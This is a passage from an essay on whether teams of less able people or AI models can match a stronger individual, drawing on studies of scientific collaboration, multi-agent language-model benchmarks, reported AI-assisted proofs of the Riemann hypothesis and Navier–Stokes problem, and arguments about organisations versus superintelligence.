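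Dividing the work also hid a gap, because in a project this size people could easily assume that somebody else had dealt with a missing piece. Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one case, the "quasithin" groups, rested on a long manuscript that its author had never finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a proof of that case, more than 1,200 pages long, only in 2004.

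So the classification is evidence that mathematics can be divided among people, but it doesn't show whether weaker mathematicians could have proved the individual cases.

### Stronger and weaker co-authors

If a research team depends mainly on its best member, the success of its papers should follow that person's record. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2019) tested this in *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, using 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents. They estimated a citation index for each person from that person's work with different partners, then checked how the members' indices predicted a team's success.

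Teams did better than people working alone, but their results were closer to the weaker member's level than to the stronger member's. The best predictor was typically close to the harmonic average, which gives more weight to low values. For two people with indices of 12 and 4, the ordinary average is 8 and the harmonic average is 6. Doubling the stronger person's index to 24 would raise the harmonic average only to 6.9, while raising the weaker person's to 6 instead would raise it to 8.

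This looks more like a conjunctive task than a disjunctive one. If co-authors only took over routine work, a weak one would slow the project down but shouldn't make the result much worse. Weak co-authors may damage the work, or leading scientists may save their best ideas for strong partners and give their students safer projects. The data can't easily separate these explanations, and citations measure attention as well as quality. The study also mostly leaves out assistants in Brooks's sense, because many of them never appear as authors.

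### When a star scientist dies

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues tracked the publications of people who had co-authored papers with 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After the death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover. The fall was larger for co-authors who worked on similar topics to the scientist who died, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas and not only money or contacts.

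A lasting fall in the co-authors' output is evidence that the stars contributed something their colleagues couldn't replace. But the fall is smaller than one would expect if the co-authors had depended on the stars' superior intelligence. They had academic posts of their own and could presumably do good work on many problems. They could also drop the projects that needed the star and start others, in which case their total output wouldn't show how many projects they had dropped.

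In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay and colleagues studied how whole fields changed after 452 such deaths. The star's collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. The outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star's leadership. So a field can lose its most prominent member and still do well, as long as other able people are ready to enter it.

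### Do mediocre scientists matter?

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in 1930 that experimental science owed much of its progress to "astoundingly mediocre" people. In 1972 the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole named this the Ortega hypothesis and argued against it. They found that physicists mostly cite the work of a small elite, and suggested that science might advance just as fast with fewer scientists. Lutz Bornmann and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2010 after finding that highly cited papers rely more on other highly cited papers than moderately cited papers do.

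Citations are a poor way to settle this. Scientists tend to cite famous people, and they often don't cite the routine measurements or failed experiments that helped them decide where to look. The Coles' evidence shows who gets credit more clearly than whose work was necessary.

Even if Ortega was right, his reason adds little to the case against hard requirements. He thought mediocre people could do useful science because its methods had become so reliable that almost anyone could apply them mechanically. Like de Prony's clerks, these people used methods that somebody else had worked out.

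### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. According to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge is a serious number theorist, and at first he published no paper, only code for the proof assistant Lean.

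Alpöge directed the work at first. He had seen two very different ideas work together on a simpler problem, and he steered Claude towards a setting where those ideas might work together again. By his own description, Claude then went far ahead of him. It proposed a key part of the construction and used areas of number theory in which he is not an expert. He announced the proof before he had mastered it.

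He could do that because a computer had checked every step. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the check independently. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof had 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, and that it passed without an error. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 as long.

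The surgical team model assumes that the leader is the most able member and that the helpers do only what the leader could have done. Alpöge led throughout, but by the end Claude was doing mathematics that he couldn't have done without a great deal of study. "Assistant" therefore describes a role, and the person or model in it can be the most able member of the team. This also changes Amdahl's limit, because the leader holds the work back less if the helper can do most of the 40% that used to require the leader's own thinking.

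Understanding the proof is taking people longer than checking it. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to it with the help of several AI models. By 22 November the draft had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements it didn't prove, although the Lean code covers them.

The proof suggests that a person can direct work beyond their own ability if they have a capable helper and a reliable way to check the result. It doesn't show that a team of weak members can do great mathematics, because this team had a strong mathematician and a model that outpaced him. It also doesn't show how little number theory the director could have known. Claude might have found the proof from the problem statement alone, in which case Alpöge only saved time, or it might have needed his starting idea, in which case neither could have found it alone. To answer both questions, someone would have to give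 Claude equally hard problems many times, with and without a starting idea, and under directors who know much less number theory than Alpöge.

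## Can teams of weaker AI models match a stronger one?

Nobody can rerun the first Polymath project without Gowers and Tao, but researchers can rerun a team of AI models with any member removed or replaced. They can measure what a model can do alone by giving it the same problem hundreds of times, which doesn't work with people because people remember. They can also copy one model to make a team of exactly equal members, then change the size of the team and nothing else. Interest in the results is partly commercial, since according to *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) several leading AI companies already offer teams of agents for programming. (An agent is a model that works in steps and can use tools such as web search.)

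Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* measured how often copies are right or wrong together, on a scale where 0 means their errors are independent and 1 means they always succeed or fail together. The average was 0.78, so even a very large team of copies that voted would beat a single copy by only about 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points. But on 5 to 20 percent of questions, at least one of thirty answers was right and the vote chose a wrong one.

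Results about models may not hold for people. A small model may be able to recite the definition of uniform convergence and still lose track of a ten-step plan, while a weak student is more likely to struggle with both. Models also learn from text written by capable people, so testing a team of them can't show whether weak members could have done the work without that help.

### Small teams against one larger model

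In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) built teams from Qwen3, a family of models in several sizes. A coordinator with 8 billion parameters (8B) planned the work and gave tasks to three helpers, which searched the web, ran code and read files. The helpers didn't communicate with one another. The table compares this team with single models that used the same tools directly. In every column, the model in charge wrote out its reasoning before acting.

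| Test | One 8B model | 8B team | One 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.5% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| GAIA (tasks that need tools) | 21.8% | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| MuSiQue (combining several facts) | 13.0% | 14.0% | 15.0% |
| HLE (expert questions in many subjects) | 3.0% | 4.0% | 6.5% |

The team roughly matched a model four times its size on most of the tests and beat it only on AIME. The AIME scores seem to correspond to 33 and 27 right answers out of 60, a gap that chance could easily produce.

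Most of the team's gain came from letting the coordinator reason, which raised the AIME score from 20% to 55%. Letting only the helpers reason raised it to 25%. Once the coordinator could reason, the helpers' size hardly mattered. On GAIA, the team scored 23.0% with 1.7B helpers and 23.6% with 32B helpers.

This is close to Brooks's surgical team, with one member planning and the others running errands. The 8B model may have done better as a coordinator than with direct access to the tools because it read a short summary of the work so far instead of the full history. That would fit the theory that splitting a task helps when accumulated material causes mistakes. So good organisation can make up for a fourfold difference in size on some tasks, which is evidence of a soft requirement. On HLE, where the small model almost always failed alone, organisation made little difference.

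In *MECoBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested teams of equal members on 96 household tasks in a simulated apartment, such as collecting two to seven objects and putting them in the right places. Each agent saw the apartment from its own position and could message the others. Each team had 60 actions in total, so three agents had 20 each. In a harder version, the researchers didn't tell the agents where the objects might be, but allowed each team 80 actions.

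| Agents | 8B, with locations | 32B, with locations | 8B, without locations | 32B, without locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 58% | 3% | 22% |
| 2 | 46% | 80% | 2% | 26% |
| 3 | 52% | 83% | 9% | 29% |
| 4 | 47% | 84% | 6% | 22% |
| 5 | 46% | 74% | not reported | not reported |

When given the locations, three small agents came fairly close to one larger agent, even though they had no more actions in total than a single small agent. The agents needed to communicate, as two small agents that couldn't send messages succeeded only 27% of the time, worse than one alone. Members of bigger teams got in each other's way, and with five 32B agents the rate at which agents grabbed for the same object reached 57%.

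Without the locations, no team of small agents succeeded more than 9% of the time. Liu and colleagues call this a "capability bottleneck", and it is the closest thing to a hard requirement in these experiments. But four small agents completed 31% of the subgoals on average, compared with 16% for one, even though each of the four had only 20 actions. Teams with more actions might have finished many more of the tasks, so the experiment shows only that adding small agents doesn't help much on a fixed budget.

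### Teams with one stronger member

A team that includes an able member should do at least as well as that member, provided the others recognise a good answer or know whom to trust. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 problems from each of five tests, using teams of four models that discussed each problem for four rounds and then voted. The last column of the table shows how often at least one member was right when answering alone, which is roughly what a team would score if it always followed the right member.

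| Test | Best single model | Team that didn't know the expert | Team that knew the expert | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| HLE (text questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

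The paper's results table doesn't support its headline claim that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their expert "even when told who the expert is". The 41.1% comes from HLE, where a team that didn't know who the expert was scored 28% against a possible 47.5%, a shortfall of (47.5 − 28)/47.5 = 41.1%. Teams that knew who the expert was fell only about 4% to 24% short of the possible score, and they beat the best single model on four of the five tests.

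Even that success relied on the researchers naming a different expert for each problem, usually a member that had got it right alone. An ordinary manager doesn't have this information. Without it, the teams did slightly worse than their best member on four tests and much worse on MATH-500, so discussion didn't replace the ability to recognise a correct answer.

The teams did much worse on ranking tasks from psychology. In one, they ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. One member had NASA's explanations of what each item was good for. The team's ranking had about 80% more error than that member's own, whether or not the others knew who the expert was.

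Transcripts suggest that the teams fell short because they compromised with their experts instead of deferring to them. In one discussion, the expert argued against moving a portable heater up the list because spacesuits control their own temperature and the crew would be on the sunlit side. Another member agreed that these were valid points, then proposed a compromise that moved the heater up anyway. Teams that compromised more did worse on two of the three ranking tasks, and teams of eight did worse than teams of two. Compromising also limited the damage from a member instructed to sabotage the ranking.

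These results suggest that teams may use expertise poorly, but they are weak evidence about how teams would do on proofs. The experts in the ranking tasks had extra information rather than greater ability, and the models were small ones from 2024. Teams can also compromise on a ranking in a way they can't on a proof.

Pairs of models have trouble working together even when neither is the expert. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave 32 models six-by-six mazes. Each partner saw a map with about half the squares hidden, and both had to agree on every move. As a control, one model received both half-maps and worked alone. Nearly all the models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone, so the difficulty came from working together. In one failed attempt, one partner wrote coordinates as row then column, and the other as column then row. Neither noticed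 initially because the start and finish, (1,1) and (5,5), look the same either way.

When a strong model worked with a weak one on a maze, the strong model's usual performance was generally the upper limit, but the result also depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when it didn't, where 1 means reaching the goal every time. A single opening message from o3 also helped two copies of gpt-4.1-mini that then continued without it. In that message, o3 told them how to describe the maze. It couldn't have given them the route, because it had seen only half the map.

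In this case, a strong member helped mainly by introducing a good notation, which the weaker members could use but hadn't thought of. Ann, Ben and Cara had the same problem with "at every x". A strong partner that joined later helped less, apparently because it copied the weaker partner's way of talking.

The household experiment suggests that a good plan isn't always enough. When Liu and colleagues put a strong model in charge of weak workers, the team completed nearly as many subgoals as an all-strong team, but its success rate was only slightly above the average of the all-weak and all-strong teams' rates. In Żywot's experiment the helpers' size barely mattered, perhaps because looking something up is easier than finding and carrying the right object.

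### Tasks that gain and tasks that lose

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, keeping the prompts, tools and total computing budget the same. In the first kind of team the agents worked independently, in the second they talked as equals, in the third they reported to a coordinator, and the fourth mixed these arrangements.

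Teams with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into separate questions. Teams of equals did 9.2% better at browsing the web. But every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse at planning in a game where each step depended on earlier ones. These percentages are relative to the single agent's score, so a team that did 70% worse scored less than a third as much.

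Proofs in real analysis probably have more in common with the planning task than with the financial one. But because the budgets were equal, each member of a team of four had only about a quarter of the computing, and used some of it on messages. The comparison can help a manager decide whether to divide a fixed budget among several agents, but it doesn't show whether a much larger team would eventually have succeeded.

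A coordinator also reduced the spread of mistakes. By the researchers' measure, teams of independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams whose coordinator checked the work before combining it.

Kim and colleagues also reported that adding agents tends to backfire once a single agent scores above about 45%. If this held generally, teams would be most useful when their members are weak. However, *PACE* (2026) looked for a break in the data and found none. High scores leave less room to improve, since an agent that scores 10% can improve by 80% but one that scores 60% can't. The single agents' scores also depended on the researchers' choice of test and model family, so the 45% figure may reflect those choices.

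### Teamwork as a separate skill

Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositional RL* that a model's solo score was a poor guide to its value to a team. They measured that value by removing one model at a time and seeing how much the team's score fell. They used five pools of models, twelve tests and twelve ways of working together, which they grouped into three families. In 12 of the 15 combinations of pool and family, solo score and value to the team were not significantly related. In the other three, the correlation was at most 0.29.

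This doesn't mean that ability is unimportant. If a team has two excellent members who know the same things, removing either one doesn't hurt its performance, but removing both might hurt it severely. The models within each pool were also fairly similar, which hides the effect of ability, as it does in studies of university students.

In a more informative experiment, they trained a 27B model to work with three larger ones. When they rewarded it for its own correct answers, it sometimes got better alone but made the team worse. On one test, its solo score rose by 6.2 points while the team's fell by 3.6. When they rewarded it for the team's answers instead, the team improved by 4.0 to 5.4 points on average, depending on how the models worked together. Under this scheme, a wrong answer could earn a reward if it helped the other models find the right one.

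Other evidence also suggests that poor teamwork causes some failures. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) examined 5,415 cases in which a model failed the team version of a task that it could do alone. In 46% of them, the model had detected a problem, for instance by questioning it, but then gave in or did not fix it.

Current AI teams may therefore do worse than the same models could with better training, so their failures are weak evidence for a hard intelligence requirement. But models may need some level of ability to work together. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), agents had to coordinate their guesses at a number without seeing what the others guessed. Most groups of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, failed, while groups of larger models succeeded.

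### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The most famous success of an AI team came in September 2026, on a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The problem is whether speeds in a smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 270 messages and 13 million tokens each. If all 10,000 had worked throughout, one agent would have needed about a century to do the same amount of work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit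 controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

The number of agents alone doesn't explain the result, because the agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", its strongest named model at the time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra already scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, so that test can barely measure how much better the new model is.

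OpenAI's staff also helped direct the agents. They gave different groups different versions of the problem. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on an easier version, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. After they solved it, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. They also switched the agents to a better-trained version of the model partway through.

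How much OpenAI's effort owed to other people's ideas is disputed. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems, and OpenAI started after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about them. OpenAI denies having seen their work. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method to theirs, but that its Euler proof was completely different.

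OpenAI does not report trying the problem with 10,000 copies of a weaker model, or with a single copy of the new one. Its account mentions GPT-6 Astra only for translating the finished proof into Lean and checking it, which took another 17 hours. The closest thing to a test of weaker models is Buckmaster and Alpöge's project. According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), they worked with Claude and Codex for almost a year, mostly using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before a breakthrough in August. But they solved a different problem, the Euler equations with an outside force, and two strong mathematicians guided the models.

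So the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't show how much was due to the number of copies and how much to the model's ability. Perhaps 10,000 copies of Astra would have found it in a month. Perhaps one copy of the new model would have found it eventually, and using 10,000 only saved time. Or perhaps it took both a very capable model and many attempts. The result shows that an AI company can now organise thousands of agents well enough to do research mathematics, which removes one practical objection to large teams.

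### A direct test

Researchers could test for a hard requirement with theorems that a strong model can prove alone and a weaker model can't. The theorems would have to be new, so that the models' training text contained no proofs of them. A formal proof checker would judge every attempt, so a team couldn't fail by overlooking a correct proof. The researchers would give the theorems, without hints, to teams of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies of the weaker model, and try several ways of organising them. They should also test teams that mix different weak models, because copies of one model miss the same things.

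The hard part is showing that the weaker model can't prove a theorem alone. If it fails 3,000 times, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as one in a thousand, and at least one of 10,000 copies working separately would then almost certainly succeed. To be fairly sure that a group of that size would succeed by luck less than 1% of the time, researchers would need about three million failed solo attempts. A method that needs less computing is to run another 10,000 copies that never communicate, with the same total computing budget as the organised team. If the team succeeds much more often than the separate copies, working together helps.

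If a team succeeded and luck couldn't plausibly explain it, that would refute the absolute version of the requirement for that theorem. If every team failed but larger teams proved more of the necessary lemmas, that would suggest a soft requirement that only a very large team could meet. If every team failed and teams of 10,000 got no further than teams of ten, that would be the best evidence yet for a hard requirement.

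Two studies come close to this test. *MoCo* (2026) found that teams of models from a pool solved, on average, 18.5% of the problems that no model in the pool had solved alone. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) used problems that all 32 of its models had failed, and found that teams solved a larger share of them as team size increased from 2 models to 32.

If "could not solve" means what it seems to, these results are evidence against hard requirements for many of the problems. But a model that fails once may succeed on another try. If four models each had a 5% chance per attempt and each tried once more, at least one would get the right answer 18.5% of the time, so *MoCo*'s average could arise without teamwork. Some of the methods in *Scaling Participation* also retrain the models, which may raise each model's own ability. Both studies compare many ways of combining models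 on a wide range of tasks, and it is unclear whether anyone has run the stricter version with proofs.

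## Can an organisation be more intelligent than its smartest member?

An organisation can outdo its members in several ways, and people who believe in hard intelligence requirements need to deny only the last.

- Speed: a hundred clerks can add up a long list of numbers sooner than one clerk.
- Breadth of knowledge: a hospital has surgeons, pharmacists and radiologists, and nobody has time to train for all three careers.
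- Reliability: a second nurse checks the dose and catches the first one's mistakes.
- Memory: records and procedures outlast the people who wrote them.
- Depth of insight: the staff work out what is wrong with a patient when the answer takes a better idea than any of them could have had.

Even the advantage in speed is limited, because a company can get through a lot of work but can't react faster than a person. Robert Miles compares a company to posting a disk full of data, which can deliver more per day than a slow internet connection, although the first byte takes days to arrive. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. Target may have spent months deciding where to put its staff, but it responds to the theft no faster than the employee who sees it.

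### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things other animals can't. According to AISafety.info, companies come closest to the collective form, because they can split a large job, such as developing a phone or running a worldwide chain of coffee shops, into pieces small enough for one person. But Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than any existing organisation.

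Bostrom also thinks that each form could eventually produce the others. For example, a large group of people might invent a smarter machine, which could then solve the problem that had defeated them. Something like this has already happened at Anthropic, where staff built a model that later did mathematics beyond Levent Alpöge's expertise. An organisation can therefore raise its own limit without hiring anybody. This doesn't refute hard requirements, since able researchers built the model and it then became the team's most able member.

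A commenter on AISafety.info's article suggested a more direct route, which is to organise many ordinary minds so that together they emulate a greater one. For example, clerks could do an AI model's arithmetic by hand, but they would need the model's parameters and an impossible amount of time. The commenter thought the structures companies have evolved might achieve something similar. That is possible in principle, but most company procedures deal with matters like invoice approval, and it is hard to see how they would combine to form a deeper thinker.

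### A company that plays Go

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on the subject, Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, imagines a company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010. The company could find its strongest player and let that person choose the moves, but it probably wouldn't play much better than that, so it would lose to the world champion. By contrast, Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could. Yudkowsky thinks that business strategy is more like Go, and that companies are usually worse at it than their smartest employee. (Yudkowsky and Miles both cite Kasparov's win against the World, but one close game is weak evidence.)

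Miles used a simple model to estimate how much a team gains by collecting everyone's ideas and keeping the best. In the model, the quality of each person's idea follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If the ideas are independent, the best one improves slowly as the team grows.

| People | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
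| 1,000 | 165 |
| 8 billion | 228 |

(Miles gave lower figures, such as 135 for a thousand people, which roughly fit a standard deviation of 10.)

On this scale, someone whose ideas averaged 180 would be worth nearly 20,000 ordinary people. Someone whose ideas averaged 260 would be worth about 10¹⁵, more than 100,000 times the world's population. So the requirement is soft in theory, but no employer could meet it just by hiring more ordinary people.

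Miles points out that real companies do worse than this. People's ideas aren't independent. If half the variation in quality comes from something the whole team shares, such as its training, the best of a thousand ideas averages only 146. Somebody, such as a manager, also has to pick the best idea. If the ideas are independent but the manager's ratings depend equally on quality and random error, the chosen idea again averages 146. If the manager can't judge quality at all, it averages 100.

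In 2016 the AI program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, partly through a move that a commentator took for a mistake. Miles argues that a company of Go players would have rejected that move if somebody had suggested it, so the company is limited by its decision-makers' ability to recognise good ideas. But a company can sometimes test an idea instead of judging it. Anyone can see that a rocket has exploded, but spotting the flaw in the blueprints takes nearly as much skill as designing a rocket. A company that can afford to blow up a few rockets can therefore choose a design that its managers couldn't have evaluated on paper.

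### Mistakes that employees can see

Yudkowsky also argues that people can often see companies' mistakes, so companies aren't superintelligent. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent "efficient" relative to you if you can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong and can't think of a better way for it to achieve its goals. A modern chess program is roughly efficient relative to an ordinary player. If one of its moves looks bad to the player, the player has probably missed something.

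Companies clearly fail this test. A company's share price often jumps when it sacks its chief executive or abandons a policy that many investors had long considered a mistake. The investors had no way to profit by correcting the mistake themselves, so it persisted.

However, a company can fail the test and still do better than everyone in it. Suppose it makes ten avoidable mistakes in a thousand decisions, and each time some employee knew better. If every employee would have made fifty mistakes alone, the company has a better record than any of them. A commenter on the page similarly objected that efficiency means something like being smarter in every way, and that very little of interest depends on it. Still, visible mistakes show that companies waste some of the ability they have.

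### Versatility

In 2012 Sebastian Benthall argued on the forum LessWrong that many organisations already have more than human intelligence. They pursue goals, hire analysts, buy computers and sometimes pay for AI research that could make them more capable. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran an AI safety organisation called the Singularity Institute, had told Benthall that organisations aren't versatile enough to count. An organisation may drill oil wells better than any person, but organisations usually aren't the best at composing music or proving theorems. He added that the brains of an organisation's members have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse.

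Benthall answered that an oil company doesn't need to compose music. That is reasonable for an oil company but doesn't help with hard intelligence requirements, because a mathematics institute does want to prove theorems. Benthall also argued that an organisation thinks with its computers as well as its staff, which looks stronger now that AI companies own warehouses of computers.

One reader replied to Benthall that companies suffer from diminishing returns. Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West had examined more than 23,000 public companies and found that profit per employee falls as companies grow, though profit is a poor measure of intelligence. They also found that cities become more productive per person as they grow.

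### The collective brain

Bigger American cities also produce more inventions per person. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, explain this with the idea of a "collective brain". In their view, people are clever mainly because they share information in communities and across generations, and much less because of raw brainpower. Most new ideas recombine old ones, so a population invents more if it is large, varied, well connected and good at passing on what it knows. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* argues that an innovation doesn't need a specific innovator, just as a thought doesn't need a specific neuron.

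Much of the evidence comes from patents. Patents per person in American counties doubled in the two decades after the railway arrived. In 1924 the United States restricted immigration from eastern and southern Europe, and patenting then fell by two-thirds in the 36 fields where eastern Europeans had contributed. Patenting by US-born Americans also fell, by 62%.

Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people learned to tie climbing knots or reproduce a picture in a photo editor, then taught the next generation of participants. Some participants could learn from more teachers than others could. In the last generation, the worst participant with more teachers did better than the best participant with fewer. This is good evidence that access to other people's knowledge can matter more than differences in talent. But the participants could see whether their picture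 matched the target, and presumably all of them were capable of tying a knot.

Henrich's mathematical model of 2004 shows how numbers could make up for ability. Everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and the next generation copies the best of those. If a typical copy falls short by α and β measures how much the copies vary, average skill rises when the population is larger than about

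e^(α/β − 0.58).

If α is 5 times β, the population needs about 83 people. If α is 10 times β, it needs about 12,400, so a skill that is twice as hard to copy needs a population nearly 150 times as large. *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* notes that people in small and large populations have the same capacity to learn in this model, but small populations tend to lose skills while large ones keep innovating.

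But the model assumes that the requirement is soft, meaning that every learner has some chance of surpassing the best person alive. It also assumes that everyone can tell who is best. If no learner could surpass that person, no population would be large enough for skill to improve.

The patent figures don't settle the question either, because larger populations would invent more even if some discoveries had hard intelligence requirements. If a discovery takes one-in-a-million ability, a country of 500,000 people probably has nobody who can make it, while a country of 50 million has about fifty. Similarly, the 1924 law kept out both brilliant and ordinary scientists.

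Muthukrishna (2026), in *The ‘lone genius’ myth is wrong and it’s holding back your business*, points out that Newton and Leibniz developed calculus separately, and that Alfred Russel Wallace would have given us natural selection if Darwin had never been born. These cases show that Newton and Darwin were replaceable, but not that ordinary people could have replaced Newton, since Leibniz was exceptional too.

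The collective brain view is most convincing about what people inherit. Some societies traditionally counted "1, 2, 3, many", and Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that schoolchildren can now solve problems that would have seemed impossible to the cleverest people in earlier societies. For example, a child can multiply 47 by 36 by adding 40 × 30, 40 × 6, 7 × 30 and 7 × 6 to get 1,692. Modern numerals make this easy because they split each number into tens and units. Good notation therefore lowers the ability a task needs, and the idea of a distance between functions does the same for uniform convergence.

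Somebody still had to take each step for the first time. Henrich and Muthukrishna say that the wheel is easy to copy but seems to have been invented only once, in Eurasia. This is a problem for the view that if one person hadn't thought of something, another soon would have.

The dispute is about how large the steps towards a discovery have to be. A slightly better boat is useful straight away, and a village can copy it without knowing why it works. If all discoveries break down into steps like that, a large population can make them without geniuses, given enough time. But half of the definition of uniform convergence is useless, so nobody would have a reason to copy it.

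The evidence that more people produce more ideas is also mixed. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that cultural complexity tends to rise with the logarithm of population, so each tenfold increase in population adds about the same amount. Music and language don't clearly evolve faster in larger populations. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of major advances and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as fast as the number of scientists grew.

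Other commenters replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy problems. One who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the first experiments were fairly simple, but that within years a publishable experiment required stacking several flawless layers and placing wires at exact points on them. Lists of great discoveries may also include a similar number from each period regardless of how much was discovered, so the decline is hard to interpret.

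Muthukrishna advises business leaders to act as "network architects" who find out what each team knows and move people between teams. Leaders can overdo this, because a well-connected group may settle too early on one solution. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900 but almost vanished after Ford's cheaper Model T appeared. Better connections should help whenever someone in the organisation already has the missing idea, but they help less if nobody there could have had it.

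### Designing an aircraft

An aircraft maker has broader expertise than any of its members, because no one person is an expert on all of wings, engines, electronics and metal fatigue. It is also faster than any of them, since its departments work at the same time, and more reliable, since they test one another's parts. It retains knowledge of what caused crashes before its engineers were born.

An organisation can handle some problems whose parts all depend on one another. Suppose every extra kilogram on an aircraft requires another half a kilogram of wing, engine and fuel to carry it. One kilogram of new equipment then adds 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2 kilograms in total. Nobody has to understand the whole calculation, because each department can update its own numbers whenever another department's figures change, until they all settle.

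One person's judgement matters more when exchanging numbers doesn't settle a question, such as whether to design a new aircraft or update an old one. The company can't try both, and it won't know for years whether it chose well. Engineers can forecast cost and fuel use, but someone has to decide which forecasts to believe and how much each one matters.

A company can also fail because nobody has combined what its staff separately know, even if many of them are clever enough to do so. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. To see the danger, someone had to know about the sensor, the software and the pilots' likely reactions, and consider them together, but probably didn't have to be a genius. Failures like this happen because information doesn't reach the right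 person, though from outside they can look like a lack of ability.

### Recognising an expert

If an organisation's best member isn't good enough, it can try to hire someone better. This doesn't refute a hard requirement, because a capable person is still doing the work, but it means the organisation isn't permanently limited by its current staff. However, people who can't do real analysis may not be able to recognise someone who can.

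A long record of clear results makes experts much easier to identify. Suppose 1,000 people say they can forecast whether sales will rise or fall. Ten of them are right 90% of the time and the rest are guessing. After five forecasts, about 31 guessers and six experts will have perfect records, so a company that hires at random from those with perfect records has a 16% chance of getting an expert. After ten forecasts, only about one guesser and three or four experts will still have perfect records, and the chance rises to 78%. The company only needs to count correct forecasts, which it can do without knowing anything about forecasting.

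An employer hiring mathematicians could ask for a formal proof of a difficult theorem and run it through a proof checker. The candidate might get the proof from an AI model, but an employer who only wants proofs may not mind.

Without a test like that, an employer could find two candidates who disagree and ask them to criticise each other. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite research suggesting that people are good at finding flaws in other people's arguments but worse at finding flaws in their own. If one candidate says that the functions nx/(1 + n²x²) converge uniformly to 0, the other can tell the employer to try x = 1/n. A calculator will give ½ for every n the employer tries, but the employer still has to understand why this rules out uniform convergence to 0.

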